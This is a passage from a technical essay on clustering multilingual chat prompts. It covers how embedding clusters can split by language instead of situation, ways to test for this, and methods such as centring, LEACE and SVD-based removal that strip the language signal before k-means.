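Labeling with a language model is cheaper, but its labels can also follow language instead of situation. Suppose it labels the refusals in Korean "respect for elders" and those in English "setting boundaries". Each label then contains only one language, so the conditional measure is zero even if the clusters separate Korean from English. In the example above, clusters that follow language would score 0 instead of 0.722. The earlier evidence that a query's language affects the cultural context of a model's answer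 makes this a realistic worry, although that evidence concerned answers rather than labels.

Labels that are too broad cause the opposite error. If the model labels every prompt in the example "personal loans", there is only one situation to hold fixed, and the perfect clusters score 0.278. An analyst could easily mistake this for a language effect and try to repair correct clusters.

One way to check a model's labels is to give it the same prompts in two languages and count how often the labels agree. Cluster summaries can also favour one language. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) used only English conversations and had GPT-4 summarise the 100 prompts nearest the centre of each cluster. In a multilingual cluster, most of those 100 prompts would probably be in the majority language, because the centre is an average and so lies closer to that language's prompts. Sampling from each language separately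 would avoid this.

### Errors in the language labels

The language labels can be wrong too. Zhao and colleagues ran lingua-py, an automatic language detector, on every turn in WildChat and counted 68 languages that appeared in more than 100 user prompts. If the detector wrongly assigned one in 10,000 of the 2,639,415 turns to a particular language, that language would appear to have about 260 prompts, enough to be counted even if nobody had written in it.

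Very short prompts are hard to label by language because they may contain no distinctive word. "No" is a word in English, Spanish and Italian. A detector that has learned a language mainly in its native script may also mislabel romanised prompts, for example by assigning Hindi in Latin letters to English or another language that uses the Latin alphabet. This could affect most of a language's prompts, since about four in five of the Hindi messages to the maternal health organisation described earlier were in Latin letters. A mixed prompt such as "Loan ke liye mana kaise karun?" has no single correct label, and neither does an English question about a pasted Chinese email. Error rates depend on the detector and the users, so the analyst has to measure them by checking a sample of each kind of prompt.

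Random errors in the language labels make a language effect look smaller than it is. If clusters follow two equally common languages exactly but a random 10% of the labels are wrong, the measured mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.53. Systematic errors can be more misleading. If the detector labels romanised Hindi as English, a romanised Hindi cluster and an English cluster that differ only in language will look like two English clusters about different subjects.

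Removing the difficult prompts can also skew the sample by language. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* dropped prompts of fewer than 32 characters before clustering. In a multilingual collection, the same limit would remove more Korean prompts than English ones of similar content. The loan prompt in the first section has 69 characters in English and 36 in Korean.

A better approach is to record script separately, since software can detect it from the characters, and to give romanised and mixed prompts their own labels. WildChat also includes each user's country and the languages their browser accepts. These are only clues, because many Hindi speakers use an English browser, but they don't depend on the wording of the prompt.

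### Translation pairs

For the next check, the analyst selects a few hundred prompts and has bilingual speakers rewrite them in the other languages as a user would type them, including in Latin letters where that is common. The program then assigns each version to the nearest existing cluster centre, and the analyst counts how often a rewritten prompt falls in the same cluster as its original.

The count has to be compared with chance, which is the probability that a random prompt in one language and a random prompt in the other share a cluster:

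e = Σ p(c | A) p(c | B)

If o is the observed rate of agreement and e is the rate expected by chance, the corrected rate is (o − e) / (1 − e). With two clusters of equal size and the same mix of languages in each, e is 0.5, so 60% agreement gives a corrected rate of 0.2. With 200 such clusters, e is 0.005, and 60% agreement gives 0.598.

The analyst also needs to know how often two paraphrases in one language share a cluster, because fine-grained clusters separate some paraphrases too. If paraphrases share a cluster 65% of the time and translations 60%, the difference in language adds little to the separation.

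In a pool made entirely of translation pairs, every situation is equally common in each language, so differences in what people ask about can't explain a skewed cluster. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) used such a pool in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, consisting of German and French summaries of 2,784 Swiss court decisions. They also used Swiss statutes in German, French and Italian, and news articles in English, German, Spanish and Chinese. The news articles came in pairs, each with an English article and a separately written article, not a translation, about the same event in another language.

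They ran k-means on embeddings from ten encoders and compared the clusters with the languages using the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between two groupings. The index is 1 when the groupings are identical and around 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The table shows the results for four multilingual encoders. The first column of figures comes from Fan and colleagues, who tested the same encoders on German and French summaries from the same source and measured how often a summary's translation was among the ten nearest texts.

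| Encoder | Translation in top ten, court summaries | Match with language, court summaries | Match with language, statutes | Match with language, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-small | 16.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Multilingual E5-base | 45.7% | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 72.2% | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Nomic-v2 | 94.4% | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

On the court summaries, the clusters matched the languages almost exactly with all ten encoders. This was true even of Nomic-v2, which nearly always placed a text's translation among its ten nearest texts. A translation search therefore can't replace counting shared clusters directly.

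Nomic-v2's clusters were unrelated to language on the statutes and almost unrelated on the news, but it split the court summaries into German and French clusters. An analyst who tested it only on statutes and news would have approved it and missed this problem. The test texts should resemble the prompts the analyst means to sort.

The values near 0.57 are worse than they look, because with three equally common languages, the index is 0.57 when one language has its own cluster and the other two share one. E5-base and E5-large may well have separated German from French and Italian almost completely.

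Kiepura and colleagues chose the number of clusters automatically, with a maximum of eight, so their results don't show that any encoder is suitable for use with hundreds. Testing with hundreds of clusters would also require a different index, because the adjusted Rand index falls when each language is divided among many clusters. If 100 equal clusters each contained only one of two equally common languages, the adjusted Rand index with language would be about 0.02, while mutual information with language would be 1 bit, the maximum possible in this case.

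Translation pairs probably make the clustering look better than it is, because real users' prompts are rarely translations of one another. The pairs also can't reveal false merges, since a program that put every prompt in one cluster would keep every pair together. To test for false merges, the analyst can add pairs in the same language that differ in one important fact, such as whether a relative needs money for surgery or for gambling.

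A prompt and its translation could correctly fall into separate clusters when the translation adds information. An English prompt may mention "a relative" without showing how formally the user speaks to them, while a Korean translator has to choose verb forms that suggest a level of formality.

### Predicting language from the embedding

If translations of the same prompt fall into different clusters, a classifier that predicts language from the embeddings can help show whether the embeddings are responsible. The analyst trains it on some of the embeddings and tests it on the rest, keeping all versions of a prompt in the same set. Translated prompts work best because, with other prompts, the classifier may identify a language by the topics its speakers ask about most.

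Kiepura and colleagues' linear classifier distinguished languages from E5-small embeddings with an AUC between 0.999 and 1.000 on the three multilingual collections. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random text in the target language above a random text in another language, so 0.5 is chance.

A high classifier score shows that the embeddings contain a language signal, but the clusters may not follow it. Kiepura and colleagues found this kind of mismatch with publishers instead of languages when they used MiniLM, a small encoder, to embed summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Oyez, LexisNexis and Wikipedia. A classifier identified the publisher with a score of 0.986, yet the clusters hardly matched the publishers (adjusted Rand index 0.08). A classifier can combine many tiny differences across the hundreds of numbers in each embedding, whereas k-means responds mainly to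 differences that add a lot of distance.

Plotting the direction in which the embeddings vary most also helps, because k-means with few clusters tends to divide the data along that direction. Fan and colleagues found that this direction separated German from French court summaries almost perfectly in multilingual E5 embeddings. *Refining Dimensions for Improving Clustering-based Cross-lingual Topic Models* (2024) ran a t-test on each number in the embeddings of product reviews to find those whose averages differed most between languages. This simpler method is quick, but it can miss a signal spread thinly over many numbers.

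A near-chance score from a linear classifier is more informative than a high one, because it makes a simple offset between languages an unlikely cause of the separation. A more flexible classifier might still find patterns that the linear one missed.

### Similarity scores in a mixed pool

Another test of the embeddings uses people's ratings of how similar two texts are. Reimers and Gurevych used sentence pairs in ten language combinations, three within one language and seven between English and another language. For each combination, they calculated the rank correlation between the encoder's similarity scores and the human ratings. They then pooled all the pairs and calculated the correlation again.

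If an encoder gives higher scores to some language combinations regardless of meaning, the pooled correlation should fall. For example, an English–English pair with little in common might score above an English–Arabic pair with nearly the same meaning.

| Encoder | Average of separate correlations | Pooled correlation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 74.4 | 73.1 | −1.29 |
| LASER | 69.5 | 68.6 | −0.92 |
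| mUSE | 81.7 | 81.6 | −0.19 |
| Reimers and Gurevych's encoder | 84.0 | 83.9 | −0.11 |

Of the four encoders, only LaBSE and LASER showed statistically significant drops. These encoders date from 2020 or earlier, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but the test still works on newer encoders.

This test is not very sensitive to separation between languages, which is the fault that matters for clustering. LaBSE lost only 1.29 points, although Reimers and Gurevych's plot showed its English sentences far from their Russian translations. One likely reason is that seven of the ten combinations pair English with another language. If the gap lowers all seven sets of scores by a similar amount, the ranking across those sets barely changes. A small drop therefore doesn't show that an encoder is safe to use with k-means.

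An analyst could test this more directly with pairs of real prompts that readers have rated for similarity. Among pairs rated equally similar, the analyst would compare the average computed similarity score of same-language pairs with that of cross-language pairs. The difference estimates the effect of language.

### Bilingual readers

The remaining check is to show bilingual readers pairs of prompts in different languages and ask whether the same answer would suit both users. If not, the readers say which fact makes the difference. Comparing their judgments with the clusters reveals false splits and false merges. The readers shouldn't know which clusters the prompts came from. At least two should judge each pair, because disagreements may mean that the instructions define a situation badly or that people understand it differently.

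Sampling is the main difficulty. If the prompts covered 200 equally common situations, only about five in 1,000 random pairs would match, so the analyst has to search for likely matches across clusters. The encoder under test would miss the matching prompts that it places far apart. Searching for keywords in each language, or using a different encoder on translated prompts, would find some of them. The resulting sample is useful for discovering errors, but to estimate how common they are, the analyst needs to know how likely each pair was to enter the sample and weight it accordingly.

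Readers should judge pairs of prompts instead of rating whole clusters. A cluster of Polish documents about invoices can make sense to a reader, who can't tell from it that the German documents about invoices are elsewhere. In Subramanya and Spanakis's study, 34 experts rated how useful the topics from three methods were on a scale from 1 to 3. BERTopic received the highest average, 2.32, even though it was the one that had put all the Polish documents together.

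Bilingual readers may not judge situations as monolingual speakers do. A Korean speaker who grew up in London might see less difference between the English and Korean versions of a family dispute than someone in Busan would.

### What has been tested on chat logs

No published study appears to apply these tests to WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M and measure how far the clusters follow language once the situation is fixed, though a less prominent one may exist. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) come closest with a remark in *WildVis*, which describes a tool for exploring both collections. They embedded the first user message of each conversation with an OpenAI encoder and placed all the languages on one two-dimensional map. Some clusters reflected differences in language, so they also made a separate map for each language.

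Separate maps give more meaningful groups within a language, but they can't show whether a Russian group and an English group concern the same situation. Other work on these collections has avoided the question by using only English. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* reports 20 clusters formed from English conversations, and Zhao and colleagues reported WildChat's task types only for English.

Existing measurements come mainly from court summaries, statutes, news articles, survey answers and rated sentence pairs. Most of these texts are more carefully written than chat prompts, and few are romanised or mix languages. WildChat would be a good dataset for running the missing test on chat prompts, since nearly half of its turns are in languages other than English. Researchers would have to add situation labels and translation pairs.

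## Removing the language signal from embeddings

When clusters follow language, an analyst can apply erasure, a transformation meant to remove one kind of information from the embeddings, here the language, and keep the rest. The analyst then runs k-means again. Erasure takes little compute because it works on stored embeddings and doesn't change the encoder. The main alternative, covered in the next section, is to translate the prompts before embedding them.

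### Subtracting each language's average

The simplest method computes the average embedding of each language and subtracts it from every prompt in that language. Jang and colleagues trace this step, known as centring, to Libovický and colleagues, who in 2020 treated a multilingual embedding as a language-specific part plus a language-neutral part. For a prompt x in language L, the new embedding is

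x′ = x − m(L) + m

where m(L) is the average for that language and m is the average of all prompts. Adding m back moves every prompt by the same amount, so it has no effect on k-means. In the toy case with the languages at +2 and −2, centring moves both to 0 and leaves only the situations to separate the prompts.

Belrose and colleagues gave a mathematical justification for centring in *LEACE* (2023). They looked for the smallest change that leaves embeddings uncorrelated with a label, assuming one knows the label of every text. The answer is

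x′ = x − Cov(x, z) Cov(z)⁺ (z − E[z])

Here z is a list with a 1 for the text's language and a 0 for every other language, E[z] is the average of these lists, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which replaces the inverse when a matrix has none. The subtracted term is the embedding that a linear regression on language predicts for the text, minus the overall average embedding. Since that prediction is the average embedding for the text's language, the formula gives the same result as centring.

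Languages can still differ after centring has given them equal averages. Suppose half the English prompts lie at +1 on some axis and half at −1, while all the Japanese prompts lie at 0. Both languages already average 0, so centring changes nothing, and k-means with three clusters still gives the Japanese prompts their own cluster. Something like this may happen in practice. In *Refining Dimensions for Improving Clustering-based Cross-lingual Topic Models*, Chang, Huang and colleagues note that embeddings from mBERT, an early multilingual model, still predicted the language accurately after Libovický and colleagues had centred them.

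### Removing the strongest directions

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias*, removed whole directions instead of averages. For each language, they embedded 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, stacked the embeddings into a matrix with one row per sentence, and applied singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds a set of perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the rows' total squared length lies along each. The researchers then removed each text's component along the first r directions for its language, v₁ to vᵣ:

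x′ = x − Σⱼ (vⱼ · x) vⱼ

If the texts in a language share a large component, the first direction lies close to their average. Removing that direction still differs from centring, which subtracts the same vector from every Korean text. Removal takes away whatever each Korean text has along the direction, including any differences in meaning.

The researchers tried this on the four question-answering models that Roy and colleagues had trained on different language pairings. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how well each model finds answers in a pool of 11 languages.

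| Training pairs | Unchanged | One direction removed | Four directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 27.8 | 36.7 | 36.4 |
| Same-language pairs, several languages per batch | 23.3 | 45.2 | 45.7 |
| Same-language pairs, one language per batch | 50.8 | 50.6 | 48.9 |
| Question and answer in any two languages | 62.6 | 59.5 | 56.5 |

Removing one direction nearly doubled the score of the model with the strongest language signal, but the model trained across languages performed worse, and worse still when more directions were removed. Yang and colleagues suspect that the leading directions in this second model carry meaning needed for the search. An analyst should therefore measure the language signal before trying to remove it.

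Chang and colleagues applied SVD to all documents at once, in order to prepare them for k-means. Their main encoder, from the company Cohere, produces 768 numbers per text, and SVD reduced these to 100 dimensions. This gathered the language differences, which had been scattered over many of the 768 numbers, into a few dimensions. SVD writes the matrix of embeddings as UΣVᵀ, where U holds the documents' positions on dimensions of equal length and Σ holds the scale of each dimension. The researchers tried two ways of weakening the language dimensions:

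- Unscaled SVD clusters the rows of U and ignores Σ, so that a large language dimension counts no more than any other.
- SVD with language dimension removal keeps the scales, uses a t-test to find the dimension whose averages differ most between the two languages, and deletes it.

Unscaled SVD doesn't remove any language information. In the toy case, it would put language and situation on the same scale, so k-means would score a split by language the same as a split by situation. The method therefore relies on the other dimensions to outweigh language.

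Chang and colleagues used 163,150 pairs of English and Chinese thesis abstracts, about 97,000 unpaired English and Chinese news items, and 50,000 unpaired English and Japanese product reviews. They formed 50 clusters and scored how coherent each cluster's typical words were across the two languages. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when a cluster's words in the two languages tend to occur in the same document or in paired documents.

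| Embeddings | Thesis abstracts | News | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.244 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| Reduced with UMAP | −0.202 | 0.019 | 0.003 |
| Ordinary SVD | −0.251 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Unscaled SVD | 0.171 | 0.086 | 0.037 |
| SVD with language dimension removal | 0.179 | 0.087 | 0.032 |

Ordinary SVD made almost no difference, so the improvement came from weakening the language dimension. Before the change, there were two clusters about financial markets, one whose typical words were all English and one whose typical words were all Chinese. Afterwards, a single cluster had typical words in both languages.

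Many analysts use UMAP to reduce the number of dimensions before clustering. In plots of the news items, it separated English and Chinese more sharply, probably because it mainly preserves local structure. It raised coherence scores slightly for the abstracts and lowered them slightly for the news and reviews. UMAP did not remove the language signal, so analysts who use it should weaken that signal first.

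The gains were much smaller on the news and reviews than on the abstracts, although the scores aren't directly comparable. For the abstracts, the researchers counted how often words occurred together in the paired abstracts themselves, but for the other two collections they used Wikipedia. The news items averaged 11 words, so they are the closest of the three to short prompts.

The results of both methods also depended on the encoder. With mBERT, deleting the language dimension lowered the coherence of the abstracts from −0.122 to −0.149, and unscaled SVD raised it only to 0.001. Each of the three collections had two languages, and deleting one dimension will not generally equalise the average embeddings of three or more languages.

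### LEACE

Centring and the method of Yang and colleagues require the language of every prompt. LEACE, the main method in *LEACE*, requires language labels only for the texts used to fit it. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure, and it works as follows:

1. Rescale the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening.
2. Find the directions along which the languages' averages now differ. With C languages, there are at most C − 1.
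3. Remove those directions.
4. Undo the rescaling.

In symbols, this is

x′ = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

where μ is the average embedding, W = Cov(x)^(−1/2) does the whitening, and Q projects onto the directions found in step 2. Of all the transformations that multiply an embedding by a matrix, add a constant and make the language averages equal, this one changes the embeddings least on average. On the texts used for fitting, a linear classifier can then do no better than one that ignores the embedding.

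With two languages, LEACE gives each text a linear score for how much its embedding resembles one language rather than the other, then subtracts the difference between the language averages in proportion to that score. If every text in the same language gets the same score, LEACE gives the same result as centring. A prompt that mixes Hindi and English would presumably get an intermediate score and an intermediate correction, whereas centring would require the analyst to choose one language for it. But the score could also depend on meaning. If honorifics raise the score of a Korean prompt, LEACE shrinks the difference between deferential and casual prompts, which is the risk described in the first section.

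Fan and colleagues tested LEACE on summaries of Swiss court decisions. For each pair of languages, they pooled 1,024 summaries that were in both languages with 1,760 that were in only one. They fitted LEACE on the whole pool, then checked how often the text nearest to a summary was its translation. The table gives results for German and Italian.

| Encoder | Translation ranked first, before | After LEACE |
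|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Multilingual E5-small | 2.7% | 54.3% |
| Multilingual E5-large | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| Nomic-v2 | 60.0% | 76.5% |

The large rise for E5-large suggests that its embeddings represented the content of the summaries well, but that language dominated the distances between them. MiniLM, which is meant for English, barely improved; erasure can't recover meaning in German or Italian text that the encoder didn't capture.

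Fan and colleagues found that, across their court and news collections, LEACE helped more when the direction of greatest variation accounted for a larger share of the total variance (a correlation of 0.79). An analyst can compute that share in advance. However, Fan and colleagues fitted and tested LEACE on the same texts, so the experiment doesn't show how well it works on new ones.

### Erasure without language labels

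To test each correction on new texts, Kiepura and colleagues fitted it on half of a collection and measured its effects on the other half. They also tried three methods that don't use language labels. The first removes the direction of greatest variation. The second runs k-means with two to eight clusters and gives LEACE the cluster numbers in place of language labels. The third gives LEACE the texts' positions along 32 directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a neural network described below.

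The table shows results for the Swiss court summaries in German, French and Italian, embedded with E5-small. Recall is the share of searches that found a summary's translation among the ten nearest texts. The other two columns show how well a linear classifier and a small neural network could still identify the language, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Correction | Linear classifier | Neural network | Recall |
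|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.492 |
| Direction of greatest variation removed | 0.906 | 0.997 | 0.897 |
| LEACE with k-means clusters | 0.577 | 0.924 | 0.969 |
| LEACE with language labels | 0.577 | 0.923 | 0.969 |
| LEACE with 32 autoencoder directions | 0.615 | 0.838 | 0.916 |

LEACE worked as well with k-means clusters as with the real language labels, because the clusters matched the languages. Removing the two directions of greatest variation instead of one raised recall from 0.897 to 0.968, which makes sense because the average embeddings of three languages can differ along two directions.

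Even after LEACE, the neural network identified the language with a score of 0.923. Search still worked well, so an analyst doesn't have to remove every trace of language. The neural network detected less of the language signal after the autoencoder version, but recall was lower, probably because that version also removed content. It is unclear whether the remaining traces affect k-means, since the researchers measured the benefits on multilingual texts through search and similarity ratings, not clusters.

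They did measure clustering on American political texts (bill summaries, executive orders and newspaper articles), each labelled with one of 21 topics, with the source of the text as the confound. Applying LEACE, fitted on source labels, to E5-small embeddings raised the share of texts that matched their cluster's most common topic from 24.2% to 35.2%. This is direct evidence that erasure can help k-means, though most texts still didn't match their cluster's most common topic. The researchers had also sampled roughly equal numbers of texts per topic from each source, and chat logs would not be balanced in this way.

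Kiepura and colleagues repeated the label-free methods with ten encoders. The table shows how recall changed when LEACE used k-means clusters, for some of the encoders and on average across all ten.

| Encoder | Court summaries, German and French | Statutes | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | +0.065 | +0.155 | +0.243 |
| Multilingual E5-small | +0.645 | +0.201 | +0.217 |
| Multilingual E5-base | +0.381 | +0.041 | +0.082 |
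| Multilingual E5-large | +0.100 | +0.017 | +0.166 |
| MXB | +0.294 | +0.397 | +0.197 |
| Nomic-v2 | +0.079 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Average of ten | +0.235 | +0.171 | +0.126 |

The small losses for Nomic-v2 came on the statutes and news, where its clusters didn't follow language, so LEACE removed whatever they did follow, possibly subject matter. This is a serious risk with a well-aligned encoder, because the method could erase the situations the analyst wants to find. Checking the clusters against even rough language labels would reveal the problem.

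An eraser fitted on one collection may also damage embeddings used for other tasks. Fan and colleagues found no harm on unseen search and similarity benchmarks, but they tested erasers for document source, not language. Kiepura and colleagues applied their erasers, including one fitted on the multilingual court summaries, unchanged to five other legal search tasks. Corrections that removed only a few directions generally had small effects. The autoencoder version lowered the average search score by 0.007 to 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing enough leading directions to alter the embeddings by the same amount lowered it by 0.006 to 0.017. These losses are modest, but they are a reason to remove only as many directions as needed to pass the translation tests.

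### Editing with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. The hope is that each position in the list, called a unit, corresponds to something recognisable, such as a language or a subject. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, used this to remove language from embeddings by multilingual E5-large in three steps:

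1. They trained an autoencoder with 262,144 units, of which at most 4,096 could be active for any text.
2. They recorded how often each unit was active in each of ten languages, and marked the units active in at least 99.9% of a language's texts.
3. For each new text, they set the marked units for its language to zero, along with those that met the threshold in several languages, and reconstructed the embedding.

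The method improved searches for passages in two multilingual pools. The search score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first 20 results, rose from 0.536 to 0.653 in the pool of ten languages and from 0.714 to 0.861 in the pool of six. Passing the embeddings through the autoencoder without removing any units gave 0.541 and 0.720, so most of the gain came from the removal.

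For Chinese questions in the larger pool, 97.7% of the irrelevant passages in the top 20 were originally in Chinese. Editing the embeddings cut that share to 40.4% and doubled the search score from 0.340 to 0.695. The score for Russian rose only from 0.274 to 0.277, so an average gain across languages doesn't mean the correction helps each one.

Kim and colleagues compared their autoencoder with removing the leading directions of the whole pool, which had little effect. Their main comparison didn't include centring or LEACE, so it doesn't show that the autoencoder is worth the extra work. They also trained the autoencoder only on texts of at least 250 tokens, much longer than most prompts, and tested it on translated passages.

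### Choosing a better-aligned encoder

An analyst can choose an encoder trained to align languages instead of correcting one, which worked better in Yang and colleagues' results. Removing language directions raised the most language-sensitive model's score to at most 45.9, while the model trained across languages scored 62.6 without any correction.

Fan and colleagues found that Nomic-v2 was much better than E5-large at matching German and Italian summaries before LEACE, but worse after it. An encoder may represent meaning well and still have a large language offset that is easy to remove. Analysts should therefore test each candidate encoder with and without erasure, on the kind of text they mean to cluster.

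Changing the encoder means embedding every prompt again, but this isn't necessarily slow. On the hardware Kim and colleagues used, E5-large took 0.82 milliseconds per text and their editing step took 0.04. For a million texts of similar length, embedding would take about 14 minutes and editing less than a minute, not counting the time to load and prepare the texts. Re-embedding is a bigger problem for systems that store billions of embeddings or have deleted the original text.

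### When languages differ in what people ask

Centring and LEACE both make the average embedding the same for every language. If people ask about different things in different languages, these averages should differ, and forcing them to be equal distorts the embeddings.

Suppose an encoder has no language signal at all. It places situation A at +1 and situation B at −1, whatever the language. Half of the English prompts concern A, so English averages 0. Among the Japanese prompts, 80% concern A, so Japanese averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Subtracting these averages gives the following positions:

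| Prompts | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| English, situation A | 1 | 1 |
| Japanese, situation A | 1 | 0.4 |
| English, situation B | −1 | −1 |
| Japanese, situation B | −1 | −1.6 |

Centring has created a gap of 0.6 between English and Japanese prompts about the same situation. With equal numbers of prompts in each language, k-means with two clusters still groups them by situation. With three clusters, it separates the English and Japanese prompts about situation A, a false split that nothing in the original embeddings would have caused.

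In general, if a share p of the Japanese prompts and a share q of the English ones concern A, the gap is 2|p − q|. If every Japanese prompt concerns A and every English one concerns B, centring moves them all to 0 and completely merges the two situations.

LEACE does more damage in this example. The averages differ only along the axis that separates the situations, so LEACE removes that axis and puts every prompt at the same point. Real embeddings have many other directions that would still distinguish the prompts, but LEACE could remove an important one. This might help explain why removing directions harmed the model trained across languages, although the questions in that test were translations, so they covered the same subjects in every language.

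Suppose situation A accounts for 50% of English prompts and 80% of Japanese prompts, and situation B accounts for the rest. A correction that makes the two languages' average embeddings equal must either merge the situations or leave a gap between the languages in at least one of them. If there were no gap, the average embedding would be a for situation A and b for situation B in both languages. English would then average 0.5a + 0.5b and Japanese would average 0.8a + 0.2b. These are equal only if a = b, which means the correction has merged the situations.

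The distortion may still be worth accepting. If the encoder also places English at −2 and Japanese at +2 on a separate language axis, a prompt is 4 away from its translation before centring and 0.6 away after. Centring is worthwhile when the language offset is much larger than the difference in subject matter, but not when the encoder is already well aligned.

There is little published evidence on how these methods perform when content and language are correlated. Fan and colleagues' mathematical argument for LEACE assumes that they are not. Kiepura and colleagues say they did not study the effect of such correlations. In the Swiss collections, every decision or statute had a version in each language. Fan and colleagues created even their unpaired texts by randomly discarding one version of each pair, so the languages covered much the same subjects.

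Chat logs don't have this balance. In the Claude conversations, centring would remove part of Japanese speakers' greater interest in elder care along with the language signal, and move their prompts away from English ones on the same topic.

### Fitting the correction on balanced prompts

The most direct remedy is to estimate each language's average embedding from prompts that cover the same situations in the same proportions. The analyst can compute these averages from translation pairs like those used for testing, then subtract them from the embeddings of the real prompts. In the example above, the two averages would be equal, so subtracting them would not move the languages relative to each other. A real language offset would appear as a difference between the averages.

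With translation pairs, the estimated offset is the average difference between the two versions. If individual differences typically depart from that average by a distance s, the error in the offset is about s/10 with 100 pairs and s/20 with 400. Centring is probably better than LEACE for a small sample, because LEACE has to estimate how several hundred embedding dimensions vary together, which is less reliable with so few texts. The analyst should test the correction on pairs left out of the fitting sample, since it will look better on the pairs used to fit it.

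Some evidence suggests that an offset estimated from one kind of text applies to another. Yang and colleagues estimated their language directions from Wikipedia and tested them on other material. They found minimal differences when they estimated the directions from other sources, including Tatoeba's translated sentences. But none of these sources resembles informal chat, and the mix of subjects on Wikipedia varies by language. Translation pairs made from real prompts are safer, provided the translators don't make the prompts more formal.

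Reweighting doesn't require translations. In the example, the analyst would count each Japanese prompt about A as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a prompt and each one about B as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 prompts. The weighted Japanese average is then 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as the English average.

This requires situation labels, which the analyst hoped to get from the clusters. Rough categories such as family, work and health might remove much of the imbalance, and a hand-labelled sample could be enough to estimate the averages. If the first set of clusters followed language, using them as the categories would fail, because no cluster would contain enough prompts in both languages to compare. Reweighting also can't help with a situation that appears in only one language, and large weights make the average depend on a few prompts.

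The same labels allow a better target for erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes between removing a concept across a whole dataset and removing it within each stratum of the task. For prompts, the second approach would require English and Japanese to have the same average embedding within situation A, and likewise within situation B. The original embeddings in the example already meet this requirement, so nothing would be erased. The requirement also matches the conditional test in the previous section.

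*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also discusses SPLINCE, which removes linear information about an unwanted concept while preserving the covariance between the embeddings and a task label. SPLINCE could preserve the axis that separates loan refusals from repayment requests, which LEACE can delete. But it still equalizes the languages' average embeddings only across the whole dataset, so it can't close the gap between English and Japanese prompts about A.

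Sparse autoencoder editing might be less sensitive to subject matter, because it removes units that are active in nearly every text of a language. It would keep a unit for loans, even if loans came up more often in Japanese. But a unit that is always active could still convey meaning by how strongly it activates, and removing it would lose that meaning. Testing the method on a collection with different subjects in each language would show which effect matters more.

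### What language labels don't capture

A correction based on language labels does not directly remove differences in register. Formal and slangy Korean prompts have the same label, so centring shifts both equally and leaves the distance between them unchanged. K-means could still separate polite Korean prompts from casual ones about the same situation.

An analyst could also label register and erase it, but register is often part of the situation. To remove only the style, the analyst could fit the correction on pairs that differ in wording but keep the relationship fixed, like those suggested earlier for testing honorifics. The experiments described here didn't include such pairs.

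Language labels also don't distinguish between scripts. Suppose Hindi prompts in Devanagari lie at +1 on a script axis and those in Latin letters at −1, and that four in five are in Latin letters. Their average is −0.6. Subtracting that average from every Hindi prompt moves the Devanagari prompts to 1.6 and the romanised ones to −0.4, so they remain 2 apart. Centring each script separately would close the gap. If the language detector labels romanised Hindi as English, centring subtracts the wrong average, and the error may be large enough to matter.

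Rare languages have too few prompts for a reliable average. Fan and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to erase source information from the embeddings of English news articles. Many of the dozens of outlets had only a handful of articles each, and erasure didn't improve the search results. The researchers suggest merging similar sources into broader categories. Merging rare languages this way would be risky unless their offsets were similar, which the analyst could check with translation pairs.

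Court summaries are an easier case than chat prompts because they are formal, their language is known and each has an exact counterpart. On Kiepura and colleagues' news articles, which are not translations of each other, LEACE with language labels raised recall from 0.597 to 0.877, a smaller gain than on the court summaries. Fan and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues, who had mixed results using LEACE for multilingual search. One possible reason they give is that search compares short queries with long documents. If short texts caused the mixed results, many chat prompts would have the same problem.

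## Translating or summarising prompts before clustering

An analyst can translate or summarise every prompt into one language before embedding it, whereas erasure changes only the embedding. The prompts then no longer differ in language or script, so the encoder can't group them by those differences. However, a translation program or language model has to interpret every prompt first, and k-means can't use any information lost in that step.

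The simplest method is to machine-translate every prompt into one language, usually English, and embed the translations. Another is to have a language model write a facet summary, a short description of one aspect of the conversation such as what the user wants, and embed that. The model can also fill in a record for each prompt, with fixed fields for the people's roles, their relationship, the request, the stakes and the setting, and the analyst clusters the records.

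The Korean prompt about the borrowing relative might come out like this:

| Pipeline | What the analyst clusters |
|---|---|
| Translation | An older relative is asking to borrow money. How should I refuse? |
| Facet summary | The user wants help declining a relative's request for a loan. |
| Fixed record | Roles: user and relative. Relationship: relative is senior, user speaks of them with respect. Request: how to refuse a loan. Stakes: not stated. Setting: not stated. |

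Another model might well mention the relative's age in its summary, but the pipeline doesn't require it to. The record is more likely to keep the age because the model has to fill in the relationship.

English prompts should go through the same step as the others. If the analyst translates only the non-English prompts, the English ones keep their slang and typing errors while the translations are in tidy prose, and k-means may separate the two groups by style. Summaries and records avoid this because the model writes one for every prompt.

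### How Clio works

Clio is the best documented of these pipelines, because Tamkin and colleagues published its instructions and settings. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, and in a pilot that year Anthropic let three outside research groups run their own studies through it. As Tamkin and colleagues described it in 2024, it works as follows:

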